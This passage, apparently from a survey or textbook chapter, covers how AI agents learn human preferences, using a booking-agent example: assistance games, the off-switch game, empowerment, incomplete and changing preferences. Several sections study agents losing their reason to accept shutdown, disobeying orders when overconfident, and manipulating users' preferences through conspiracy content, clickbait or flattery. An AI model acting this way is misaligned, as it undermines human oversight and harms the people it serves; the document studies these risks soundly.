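When two clips end in the same place, the expected value of that place cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Choices between clips that end in different places also reveal what the person expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if rewards and expected values together reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips, the rewards alone give the right preferences between complete futures. This holds even if the person is wrong about how the world works.

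The proof assumes that the person's preferences between complete futures follow from some reward function, and that the person judges each clip by imagining how it would continue, using the same picture of the world every time. In that picture, the starting point can't affect how things go in the very long run. This excludes someone who thinks one wrong turn would leave them stranded for good.

An agent that already knows a person's rewards can instead infer their beliefs from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player who is serving and earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Since the player's goal is known, an odd choice of serve is evidence about what they believe.

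### Choices compared with written instructions

A person can also tell the agent what they want. Their words are behaviour too, so the agent still needs a choice model to interpret them. But it is usually safer to assume that someone is sincere than that all their habits serve their interests. Even sincere people may not be able to describe their preferences well.

Ellis and Huang, who gave the example of the badly chosen cheap flight, compared learning from choices with learning from written instructions in an experiment with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with money prizes. With those choices in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 choices and the other received the instructions. Each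 agent then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to take the task seriously because the agents' decisions could determine their bonus.

The lottery pairs came in three types. In the easy ones, one lottery was clearly better. The hard ones had closer values or more outcomes. The "behavioural" ones tested for patterns like the Allais paradox. One such test offers a choice between a sure prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then repeats the choice with both probabilities divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choice both times, but many people switch.

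| Later choices predicted correctly | From 13 choices | From the written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| easy pairs | 99% | 95% |
| behavioural pairs | 70% | 66% |
| hard pairs | 69% | 66% |
| all pairs | 74% | 71% |

The difference is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a choice in 13. An agent with no information about the person got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt added six. A standard economic model of risk, fitted to each person's 13 choices, got 75%, so the language model probably used the choices about as well as one could expect.

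Two choices from the hard or behavioural pairs were enough to match a prompt, but two easy choices raised the result only from 65% to 68%. This fits Laidlaw and Russell's finding, since nearly everyone makes the same choice when one lottery is clearly better.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about booking trips. The lotteries were small, listed every prize and probability, and resembled the ones participants had already seen. A traveller's past bookings may contain nothing about a new circumstance, such as travelling with a baby, which the traveller could explain in one written sentence. The experiment also measured whether an agent predicted the person's later choices, not whether it served them well. If someone made the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copied the mistake scored a point, so the experiment does not help solve the identification problem.

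The participants' prompts seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When the researchers had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices, an agent using that prompt got 73% right, about the same as an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' prompts. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude wrote more often about expected value.

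People whose choices fitted expected utility did about equally well with either method. Each departure from expected utility lowered the result by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people whose choices depart from it more often have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but not describe.

Results differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. The agent based on choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent based on the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them (82%) picked an agent they believed was at least as good as the other, so the problem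 was that their beliefs about the agents were often wrong.

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found similar results overall. An agent could use both kinds of evidence, but it then has to decide what to do when they conflict. Ellis and Huang gave each model both the choices and the prompt. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. An agent could therefore make different decisions for the same person, given the same record and instructions, depending on which model it ran on.

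## Sharing the decision with the person

An agent that studies old bookings assumes the traveller made them without an agent in mind. That assumption stops being realistic once the traveller knows an agent is trying to help. They may book one trip in a particular way to show the agent what they like, or leave a choice open because they expect the agent to choose well. The agent can also do part of the job and leave the rest to the traveller.

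### The assistance game

The standard model of this situation comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later work mostly calls it the assistance game. It is a Markov decision process with two players, and it goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a reward function for the person. Both players know the probabilities, but only the person sees which reward function came up.
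2. The person and the agent each choose an action.
3. The two actions, the state and the person's reward function determine a single reward, which counts for both players.
4. Each player sees what the other did, the state changes, and the game continues from step 2. Later rewards count for less.

The agent's goal never changes. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

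A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this pair can be found by solving a single partially observable decision process, the kind of model Boutilier used for interviews. They also proved that in some best pair, both players need to consider only the current state and the agent's current belief about the reward function. Because the rewards are numbers, the game requires the candidates' strengths of preference to be on a common scale.

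### Actions that earn and inform

In the paper's main example, a person who needs office supplies first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the agent initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one staple and one paperclip, worth 1. But after seeing two staples the agent makes 90 more, worth 45.9, while after seeing one of each it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the agent's work. In general, two staples lead to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, one of each is better than two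 paperclips when θ is below about 0.55.

A person can also show the agent what they want without losing any reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building task in which each player has two actions. The same payoffs fit a return trip where the traveller books the outward journey and the agent then books the way back. The traveller wants either the train both ways or one train and one flight, in either order, and the agent does not know which. Each right booking earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

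| Outward, return | Wants two trains | Wants one of each |
|---|---|---|
| train, train | 2 | 0 |
| train, flight | 0 | 2 |
| flight, train | 0 | 2 |
| flight, flight | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gives the two-trains candidate a probability of 20%, and assumes that the traveller books the outward journey as if no agent existed. A traveller who wants two trains would then book a train, while one who wants one of each would be equally likely to book either. If the agent sees a train booking, it raises the probability of "two trains" only to 33%, so it books a return flight. If it sees a flight booking, it concludes that the traveller wants one of each and books a return train. A traveller who wants two trains therefore can't get them, whichever they book first. The same happens whenever the agent's initial probability is below one third.

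The agent can avoid this by working out how a traveller who understood the agent would behave. Suppose the agent just described sometimes books the worse ticket, following the exponential choice model with α = 1. It books a return train 34% of the time after an outward train, and a return flight 12% of the time after an outward flight. A traveller who wants one of each then expects 1.32 from booking a train and 1.76 from booking a flight, so they book the flight. A traveller who wants two trains expects 0.68 from a train and −0.24 from a flight, so they book the train. A more sophisticated agent can infer from an outward train that the traveller wants two trains and book another one, so both kinds of traveller get 2.

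This agent books a return train in both cases. It could have done so without inferring what the traveller wants, because the traveller can then get either wish by choosing the outward journey. In this example, the traveller benefits from being able to control the result.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if each candidate has its own distinguishing actions and using them carries no penalty. The calculation is then about as fast as planning for a known goal. These conditions are demanding because the person needs at least as many actions as there are candidates. The office-supplies example doesn't meet them because the message carries a penalty of 0.02. The paper tests the method by computing its results on the block task, without human participants.

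### People who don't play the best strategy

The obvious objection is that real travellers don't reason like this. They would have to predict how the agent will interpret a booking, and they may gain very little by sending the right signal. In the return-trip example, that gain shrinks exponentially as the simpler agent becomes less likely to book the wrong ticket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their best pair of policies assumes someone can program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

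Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their agent responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. But a wrong model can still make the agent do worse. Suppose travellers in the example book the outward journey as if they were booking alone. The simple agent earns 2 for the 80% who want one of each and nothing for the 20% who want two trains, an average of 1.6. The sophisticated agent earns 2 for those who want two trains, but it misreads half of the others and averages only 1.2. It does better than the simple agent only if travellers learn how it reacts.

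Another reply is to give the agent a more realistic model of how the person chooses. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve assistance games, which no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, went further and learned the model from recordings of people.

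In one assistance game, an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

The best version of a standard reinforcement-learning method built only 7% of the house, probably because it had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

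Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. After ten minutes, real participants had built 80% of the house. Simulated people trained only to earn reward had built almost all of it, while those trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions had built at most 41%, because their small errors accumulated. Those that combined imitation with planning had built about 75%, and the researchers trained their final assistant with a simulated person of this kind.

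Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

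This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with people who have never studied the best strategy. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the goal was a specific house and every correct block counted equally. The assistant had to work out what the person was building, but not how much they cared about each part.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an agent who start without a shared understanding could develop one through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with *T* rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the agent sees the action and responds, and both learn the reward, a number from 0 to 1. The preference can change between rounds.

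The paper measures success by assistance regret. It takes the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, where one policy turns the person's preferences into actions and the other turns those actions into responses. For a chosen fraction α, assistance regret is

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward the players actually earned).

Finding the best pair is hard even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose a commuter can press one of two buttons each morning, and the agent has to assign a ticket to each button. There are six equally common kinds of day. An early train suits kinds 1, 2 and 3, a late train suits 4, 5 and 6, and a bus suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The bus is the most useful single ticket, but the bus and either train cover only five kinds of day, while the two trains cover all six.

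With many buttons and tickets, this becomes a problem called maximum coverage. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of the best coverage, or about 63%, is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm for assistance can guarantee more than that fraction of the best pair's reward while its regret grows clearly more slowly than *T*. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

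The paper also gives efficient algorithms that reach this limit. They rely on each extra response adding less when the agent already has other useful ones. The person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, and the agent's algorithm adapts quickly when it does. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret at α = 1 − 1/*e* grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy through a series of actions, regret grows no faster than √*T*, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

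If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57, but that is a worst case for large problems. With three preferences, two buttons and three tickets, there are only 72 pairs of policies, and a computer can check them all. The more serious limitation is that the person also has to follow an algorithm, so the objection about unrealistic strategies applies here too. The agent also needs a numerical reward after every round, and a traveller who can only say which of two trips was better can't provide one.

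### When to hand the decision back

The simplest way for an agent to share a decision is to propose an action and wait for approval. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this setup to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. Their agent can act immediately, do nothing, or announce its plan and let the person stop it.

Suppose the booking agent finds a nonrefundable flight. There is a 0.6 probability that the traveller would want it, in which case booking it is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that they would not, in which case booking it is worth −8. Doing nothing is worth 0.

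- **Booking immediately** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- **Deferring to a traveller who never errs** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0, because they approve the flight only if they want it.
- **Deferring to a traveller who errs with probability *e*** is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 8 = 6 − 9.2*e*.

Deferring beats booking when 6 − 9.2*e* > 2.8, that is, when *e* is below about 0.35. So the agent should defer even to a traveller who answers wrongly a third of the time.

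If deferring has no downside of its own and the traveller never errs, the agent needs neither strengths of preference nor probabilities to decide whether to defer. Under a candidate ranking that puts the flight above doing nothing, the traveller approves it, and the result is the same as if the agent had booked it immediately. Under a ranking that puts the flight lower, the traveller stops it, and the result is the same as if the agent had done nothing. Deferring is therefore at least as good as booking immediately or doing nothing under every ranking.

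If the traveller can make mistakes, the strengths of the preferences matter again, not just their ranking. If an unwanted flight is worth −1 instead of −8, the ranking is the same, but booking immediately is now worth 5.6 and deferring is worth 6 − 6.4*e*. The agent should then defer only if the traveller errs less than about 6% of the time. The burden that deferring places on the traveller has a similar effect. With the original numbers and no errors, deferring is worthwhile if that burden is less than 3.2, but with the milder loss it must be less than 0.4.

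The agent also has less reason to defer when it is more confident. With the original values of +10 and −8, an agent that is 99% sure the traveller wants the flight should defer only if the traveller errs less than 0.8% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has information about what it is supposed to do that the toddler lacks.

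A designer could make an agent defer more often by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. But in the paper's calculations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the agent can learn about the person's preferences only by deferring. An agent with another source, such as the traveller's emails, might prefer to read those and decide without consulting the person.

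### What the agent knows and the person doesn't

Even a traveller who reasons perfectly can approve the wrong ticket if they don't know that its connection no longer runs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may do better in such cases if it doesn't always defer to the person.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

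| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1 and approving on version 2, for an average of 1. The agent does better by asking only about the version 2 program and running the version 1 program, which loses 1 at worst, without asking. The average is then 7/4.

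If the person knows everything the agent knows, always deferring is among the best policies, and if the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or the agent less, makes the best agent defer less often. But if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the person. A booking agent can often pass on what it has observed by adding one sentence to its question, such as "The connection in Lyon no longer runs."

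People can also give orders that don't serve them well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that follows every order with one that uses all past orders to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes errs and the agent's model of them is right, the agent that infers does better on average. The more errors the person makes, the more this agent can eventually gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns what the person wants.

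The advantage over blind obedience depends on the agent's model of what the person cares about. An agent whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys. An agent whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more often than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. They also suggest a way to detect missing ones. With one common method of inference, an agent should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if the agent would refuse that order, its model probably leaves something out.

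*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the possible reward functions can also remove an agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an agent that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the agent may decide that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes and bring vanilla anyway. An agent that still had some doubt would treat the request as evidence of what the person prefers.

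### Deferring requires doubt

In the off-switch game, the agent starts with a belief about the person. Benavoli and colleagues add the step in which it forms that belief, using a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The message is a set of choices the person has made between pairs of options. The agent uses these choices to estimate the person's utilities, then acts, does nothing or defers.

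Deferring is provably always optimal if the person never errs and the agent is uncertain. If the person can err and the agent has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. An agent that is certain which option is better, even if it is wrong, expects deferring only to add a chance of error. Modelled uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a person who can err, but it isn't sufficient, because the person may err so often that the agent should decide anyway.

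Many machine-learning systems give a single best estimate and no measure of uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an agent that used such an estimate never deferred. Agents that used any of three approximations to a full probability distribution sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference. For a designer, whether the agent represents its uncertainty matters more than how precisely it does so.

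If messages carry a penalty, an agent without uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never errs. A person who wants to stay in charge should therefore not penalise the agent much for asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which contains the first version of these results, notes as limitations that its model assumes the person and the agent both know the correct prior, which is unlikely in practice, and that they interact only once.

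### Keeping options open

An agent can sometimes postpone the choice instead of asking. If it can reserve a flight, a train and a bus for free, the traveller can pick one on the day and will get their favourite, whichever of the three candidate rankings is theirs. The reservations are then worth as much as knowing the full ranking in advance.

Adding an option to a menu can't hurt a person who chooses well and freely, because they can ignore it. As with free deferral, this is true whatever the person's ranking and however strong their preferences. The economist David Kreps developed this idea into a theory of flexibility in 1979. He considered people who rank menus knowing that they will choose from one later, and found simple conditions under which they behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. Such a person values a menu by finding the best option in it for each possible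 taste and adding up the utilities of those options. A booking agent can value menus in the same way, using its candidate rankings in place of future tastes.

When neither menu contains the other, the agent needs more than the rankings to compare them. A choice between flight and bus is better for a bus-first traveller than a choice between flight and train, but worse for a train-first one. Which menu is better depends on how likely the traveller is to have each ranking and how strong the preferences are. Reservations also tend to cost money, and a long menu takes time to read and makes mistakes more likely.

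### Helping without guessing the goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment. Empowerment is high when the person can reach many different future states and their actions largely determine which one they reach. The assistant doesn't need a model of the person's reward function, so it doesn't have to separate their preferences from their errors.

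*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write text such as computer code. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant on text that people have written. At each point, another language model estimates how predictable the next words are, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation that stays above a set level of predictability. It therefore fills in routine code and stops when the person has a design decision to make. A booking agent that worked this way would enter the traveller's name and address but let them choose between train and flight.

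Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also describe their agent as empowering, but it empowers people by inferring their goals. People can reach any of the possible goals because the agent interprets their actions correctly.

Empowerment is only a proxy for what the person wants, and the travel example shows where the two differ. Suppose an agent can reserve either three flights at different times or one train seat and one bus seat. An agent that counts reachable outcomes would reserve the flights. But if the middle outcome has a utility of 0.5, a traveller who doesn't care about the departure time gets an expected utility of 0.40 from the flights and 0.80 from the other two seats. The agent needs some idea of the traveller's ranking to recognise that the flights may be less useful. The traveller also wants to arrive eventually, and every journey closes off other options, so an agent that cared only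 about keeping options open would prefer that the traveller never set out.

Predictability doesn't measure how much is at stake. If 95% of travellers choose a nonrefundable fare, an agent with a threshold of 90% will choose it for everyone, including a traveller who may have to cancel because of a sick parent.

More options can harm a person who doesn't choose well. A traveller trying to save money may ask the agent not to show first-class upgrades, because they know they would buy one. An agent that maximised the number of outcomes the traveller could reach would show the upgrades anyway.

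## When the person has no complete or stable ranking

A traveller who asks the agent to hide first-class upgrades ranks an upgrade low when giving the instruction but high when looking at the offer, so no single ranking describes them. Almost every method so far has assumed that the person has one complete ranking, which stays the same while the agent learns it. Not knowing such a ranking is only one of four situations the agent may be in, and asking the person a question has a different effect in each.

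| Situation | Example | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|
| the agent doesn't know the order | The traveller prefers the train to the bus but has never mentioned it. | The agent learns the preference. |
| the person hasn't formed an order | The traveller has never thought about night trains. | The person forms a preference while answering. |
| the person can't compare the outcomes | The traveller knows both the cheap night coach and the expensive dining car well, and finds neither better. | A forced answer is partly arbitrary. |
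| the order changes | The traveller loves flying until a year of the agent's train bookings changes their taste. | The answer may stop being true. |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. It models a decision in three steps. A traveller choosing between two tickets, for example, judges each by separate standards, such as comfort and price, then tries to weigh these judgments against each other, and then chooses. The weighing can fail, which leaves the tickets incomparable. Its result can also depend on the circumstances, so an agent that mentions the price first may help to create the preference it then records. Before the agent asks about something new, it should give the main facts about both options.

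### Telling incomparability from a tie

Suppose the traveller has no preference between the train and the bus. They may find the two equally good, or they may be unable to compare them. To find out which is true, the agent can make one option slightly better and ask again. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

Suppose the train now comes with a free coffee, and the traveller likes it better that way. If they had considered the plain train and the bus equally good, they would have to prefer the train with coffee to the bus. So if they still prefer neither, they did not consider the plain train and the bus equally good.

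The test can mislead if the traveller doesn't notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues model such a person with a single utility function and a threshold below which two options seem alike. Suppose the threshold is 10, the train is worth 50, the bus 55 and the coffee 12. The traveller notices that the coffee improves the train, but can't tell the improved train, at 62, from the bus. When two options seem alike to this traveller, improving one by more than twice the threshold always makes the traveller prefer it. But if the traveller can't choose because comfort conflicts with price, even a large improvement in comfort may not create a preference.

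Incomplete preferences can look much like the agent's own uncertainty. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that any partial order of finitely many outcomes, one that may leave some pairs unranked, is equivalent to a list of complete rankings. The person prefers one outcome to another exactly when every ranking on the list places it higher. If the traveller likes the flight best and can't compare the train and the bus, the list is "flight, train, bus" and "flight, bus, train". An agent could have the same two candidate rankings for a traveller with a complete order, but more evidence could then eliminate one. If the traveller's preferences are incomplete, both rankings stay on the list permanently, and giving each a probability of 50% would describe nothing about the traveller.

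### What happens when the agent forces a choice

Most methods for learning preferences ask people to pick one of two options and don't accept "neither". Benavoli and colleagues use a model to show how this makes a rational person look irrational. The person in the model has two utility functions, for instance one for comfort and one for price. When forced to choose between options that the two functions rank differently, the person combines the functions with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next.

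Suppose the train scores 8 for comfort and 3 for price, while the bus scores 3 and 7. The traveller then picks the train whenever comfort gets more than 4/9 of the weight. If that weight is normally distributed with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick the train about 71% of the time and the bus about 29%. Neither choice is a mistake, because neither ticket is better overall, but an agent that assumes a complete ranking will conclude that the traveller prefers the train and picks the bus by mistake 29% of the time.

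This conclusion gives the agent less reason to defer. In the milder version of the nonrefundable flight example, deferring was worthwhile only if the error rate was below about 6%, so an agent that applied the 29% rate there would book without asking. If it were also certain of the traveller's utilities, it would never defer.

An agent could limit the damage by estimating error rates separately for different kinds of choice. In this model, the apparent errors grow with the conflict between the two utility functions and disappear when one ticket is better on both. This pattern would give the agent good evidence of incomparability. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often real people choose this way, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

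### Better answers to offer

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable. The agent then learns several utility functions instead of one. They tested this in a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, where the simulated person could keep both options. The method recovered two hidden utility functions well enough to reproduce the choices.

When the person can give this answer, deferring to them is again never worse than acting or doing nothing, provided they never err. The guarantee is weaker than the one for complete preferences, because the agent may now also be unable to compare acting with deferring. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that a person who can't compare a proposal with the status quo keeps the status quo, so the status quo matters more than it would for someone with a complete ranking.

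For a booking agent, a good set of answers would be:

- the train
- the bus
- they are equally good
- I can't compare them
- I haven't decided yet

If the traveller says "I haven't decided yet", the agent has a reason to give them more information or time, perhaps with a free reservation. When the traveller says "I can't compare them", the agent may still need to book something. It can ask which ticket to book today and record the reply as a decision about this trip, not as a lasting preference. Some people will probably choose "I can't compare them" to avoid thinking, so the agent should save the question for choices that matter.

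An agent acting on incomplete preferences also needs to remember which options it has turned down. Suppose it has reserved a train seat with free coffee. The traveller can't compare this with the bus, so the agent switches to the bus. The traveller can't compare the bus with a train seat without coffee either, so the agent switches again. Each step seemed harmless, but the traveller has lost the coffee. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with Thornley and Petersen's rule of never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. An agent following this rule would refuse the seat without coffee.

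### Planning with a partial order

When results are uncertain, the agent needs a version of stochastic dominance that works for partial orders. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, by Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, develops one for goals such as "visit the museum, then the market". One trip can achieve several goals, so the model keeps only the most preferred ones. If the traveller prefers the sea to the mountains, a trip that passes both counts the same as one that passes only the sea. One trip is at least as good as another if each goal kept for the first is at least as good as some goal kept for the second.

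Take three goals: arriving by flight, by train or by bus. The traveller likes the flight best and can't compare the other two. The agent considers every set of outcomes that includes everything better than any of its members. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of landing in each of these sets, and a higher chance for at least one. Suppose three tickets are on sale:

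- **Ticket C:** flight 50%, train 30%, bus 20%
- **Ticket D:** flight 40%, train 40%, bus 20%
- **Ticket E:** flight 60%, bus 40%

| Chance of | Ticket C | Ticket D | Ticket E |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| flight or train | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| flight or bus | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ticket C dominates ticket D, so the agent can discard D. Neither C nor E dominates the other, because C gives a better chance of the flight or the train and E gives a better chance of the flight or the bus. Asking more about the order of the three outcomes won't help, because the traveller doesn't rank them any further. The agent can ask the traveller to compare C and E directly, but the traveller may find those incomparable too.

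The test above uses what Rahmani and colleagues call the strong ordering. They also consider two less cautious orderings. For each outcome, the weak ordering compares only the chances of getting that outcome or better, while the weak* ordering compares the chances of avoiding that outcome and everything worse. All three are equivalent for a complete ranking, and they also give the same result in the three-goal example. They can give different results if there is a fourth outcome worse than the others, such as not arriving at all.

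Suppose a cautious ticket gives a 50% chance of the train, 30% of the bus and 20% of not arriving. A bold ticket gives a 30% chance of the flight, 20% of the train and 50% of not arriving. The numbers come from an example in the paper.

| Chance of | Cautious ticket | Bold ticket | Orderings that count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| flight or train | 0.5 | 0.5 | all three |
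| flight or bus | 0.3 | 0.3 | all three |
| flight, train or bus | 0.8 | 0.5 | strong, weak* |

The weak ordering ranks the bold ticket higher, the weak* ordering ranks the cautious one higher, and the strong ordering ranks neither above the other. An agent that uses the weak or weak* ordering therefore makes a judgment about risk for the traveller. The strong ordering avoids this because, by the same reasoning as for complete rankings, a ticket that dominates another under it has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the partial order.

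Rahmani and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy dominates. They add a record of progress towards each goal to the state of the Markov decision process, and treat the chance of ending in each relevant set as a separate objective. They prove that a policy is undominated if no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. The agent can find such policies by giving each objective a weight and maximising the weighted sum.

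The test case is a simulated robot bee that pollinates a garden. The owner's favourite result is that the bee pollinates tulips first and then another flower. The least favourite is that it pollinates at most one kind of flower, and not tulips. The owner can't compare the two results in between, which are pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower but not tulips first. The battery lasts 12 steps, and rain or a passing bird can delay the bee. None of the computed policies reached the favourite result more than about 24% of the time.

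With one set of weights, the bee pollinated two kinds of flower without starting with tulips 69% of the time, and pollinated tulips alone 18% of the time. With another set, the figures were 1% and 74%. Neither policy dominates the other, so the weights determined a choice that the owner had left open. Even fixed weights don't ensure stable behaviour. With equal weights, making the bee's movements less reliable raised the chance that it would pollinate two kinds without starting with tulips from 5% to 82%. An agent that uses this method should show the person a few very different undominated policies instead of choosing the weights itself.

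### Serving a person who changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may know both rankings perfectly and still not know which to serve.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to include the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so a designer has to decide which function to use to score each step. They ask what the agent would have reason to do to the person under each choice.

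**Serving the current ranking** can reward the agent for making the person easier to please. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it changes his mind, and each later one is worth +100. The total over three steps is +100, so by this measure the agent should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, a traveller might get 6 units of satisfaction per trip as a train lover but 8 as a bus lover. If converting them causes 20 units of annoyance, the agent gains by doing so when they take more than ten trips.

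Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model in which the person can change their mind once, permanently. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, because it counts the user's pleasure today and ignores the later loss of trust. Comparing the 6 with the 8 also requires a common scale for two states of mind, which is as hard to justify as a common scale for two candidate rankings.

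**Serving the initial ranking** stops the agent from gaining by making the person easier to please. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the agent learns his preferences, the agent has reason to keep him believing in them, even if he later starts to doubt them. The agent may also push a person away from their initial state of mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable.

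**Serving the final ranking** lets the agent do anything that wins the person over by the end, though it seems sensible because people often judge better in hindsight. In Bob's case, a single step is enough to win him over. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which can reward flattery and hiding information.

They compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. One that they propose accepts a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. This requires no common scale, because each comparison is made within a single state of mind. But if Bob might become a conspiracy theorist, the agent may only do nothing. The objective would also stop a booking agent from persuading a reluctant traveller to try a night train, even if the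 traveller would be glad of it later.

The mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad, so somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate. If Bob's example involved music lessons that he disliked at first and later loved, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which changes are legitimate.

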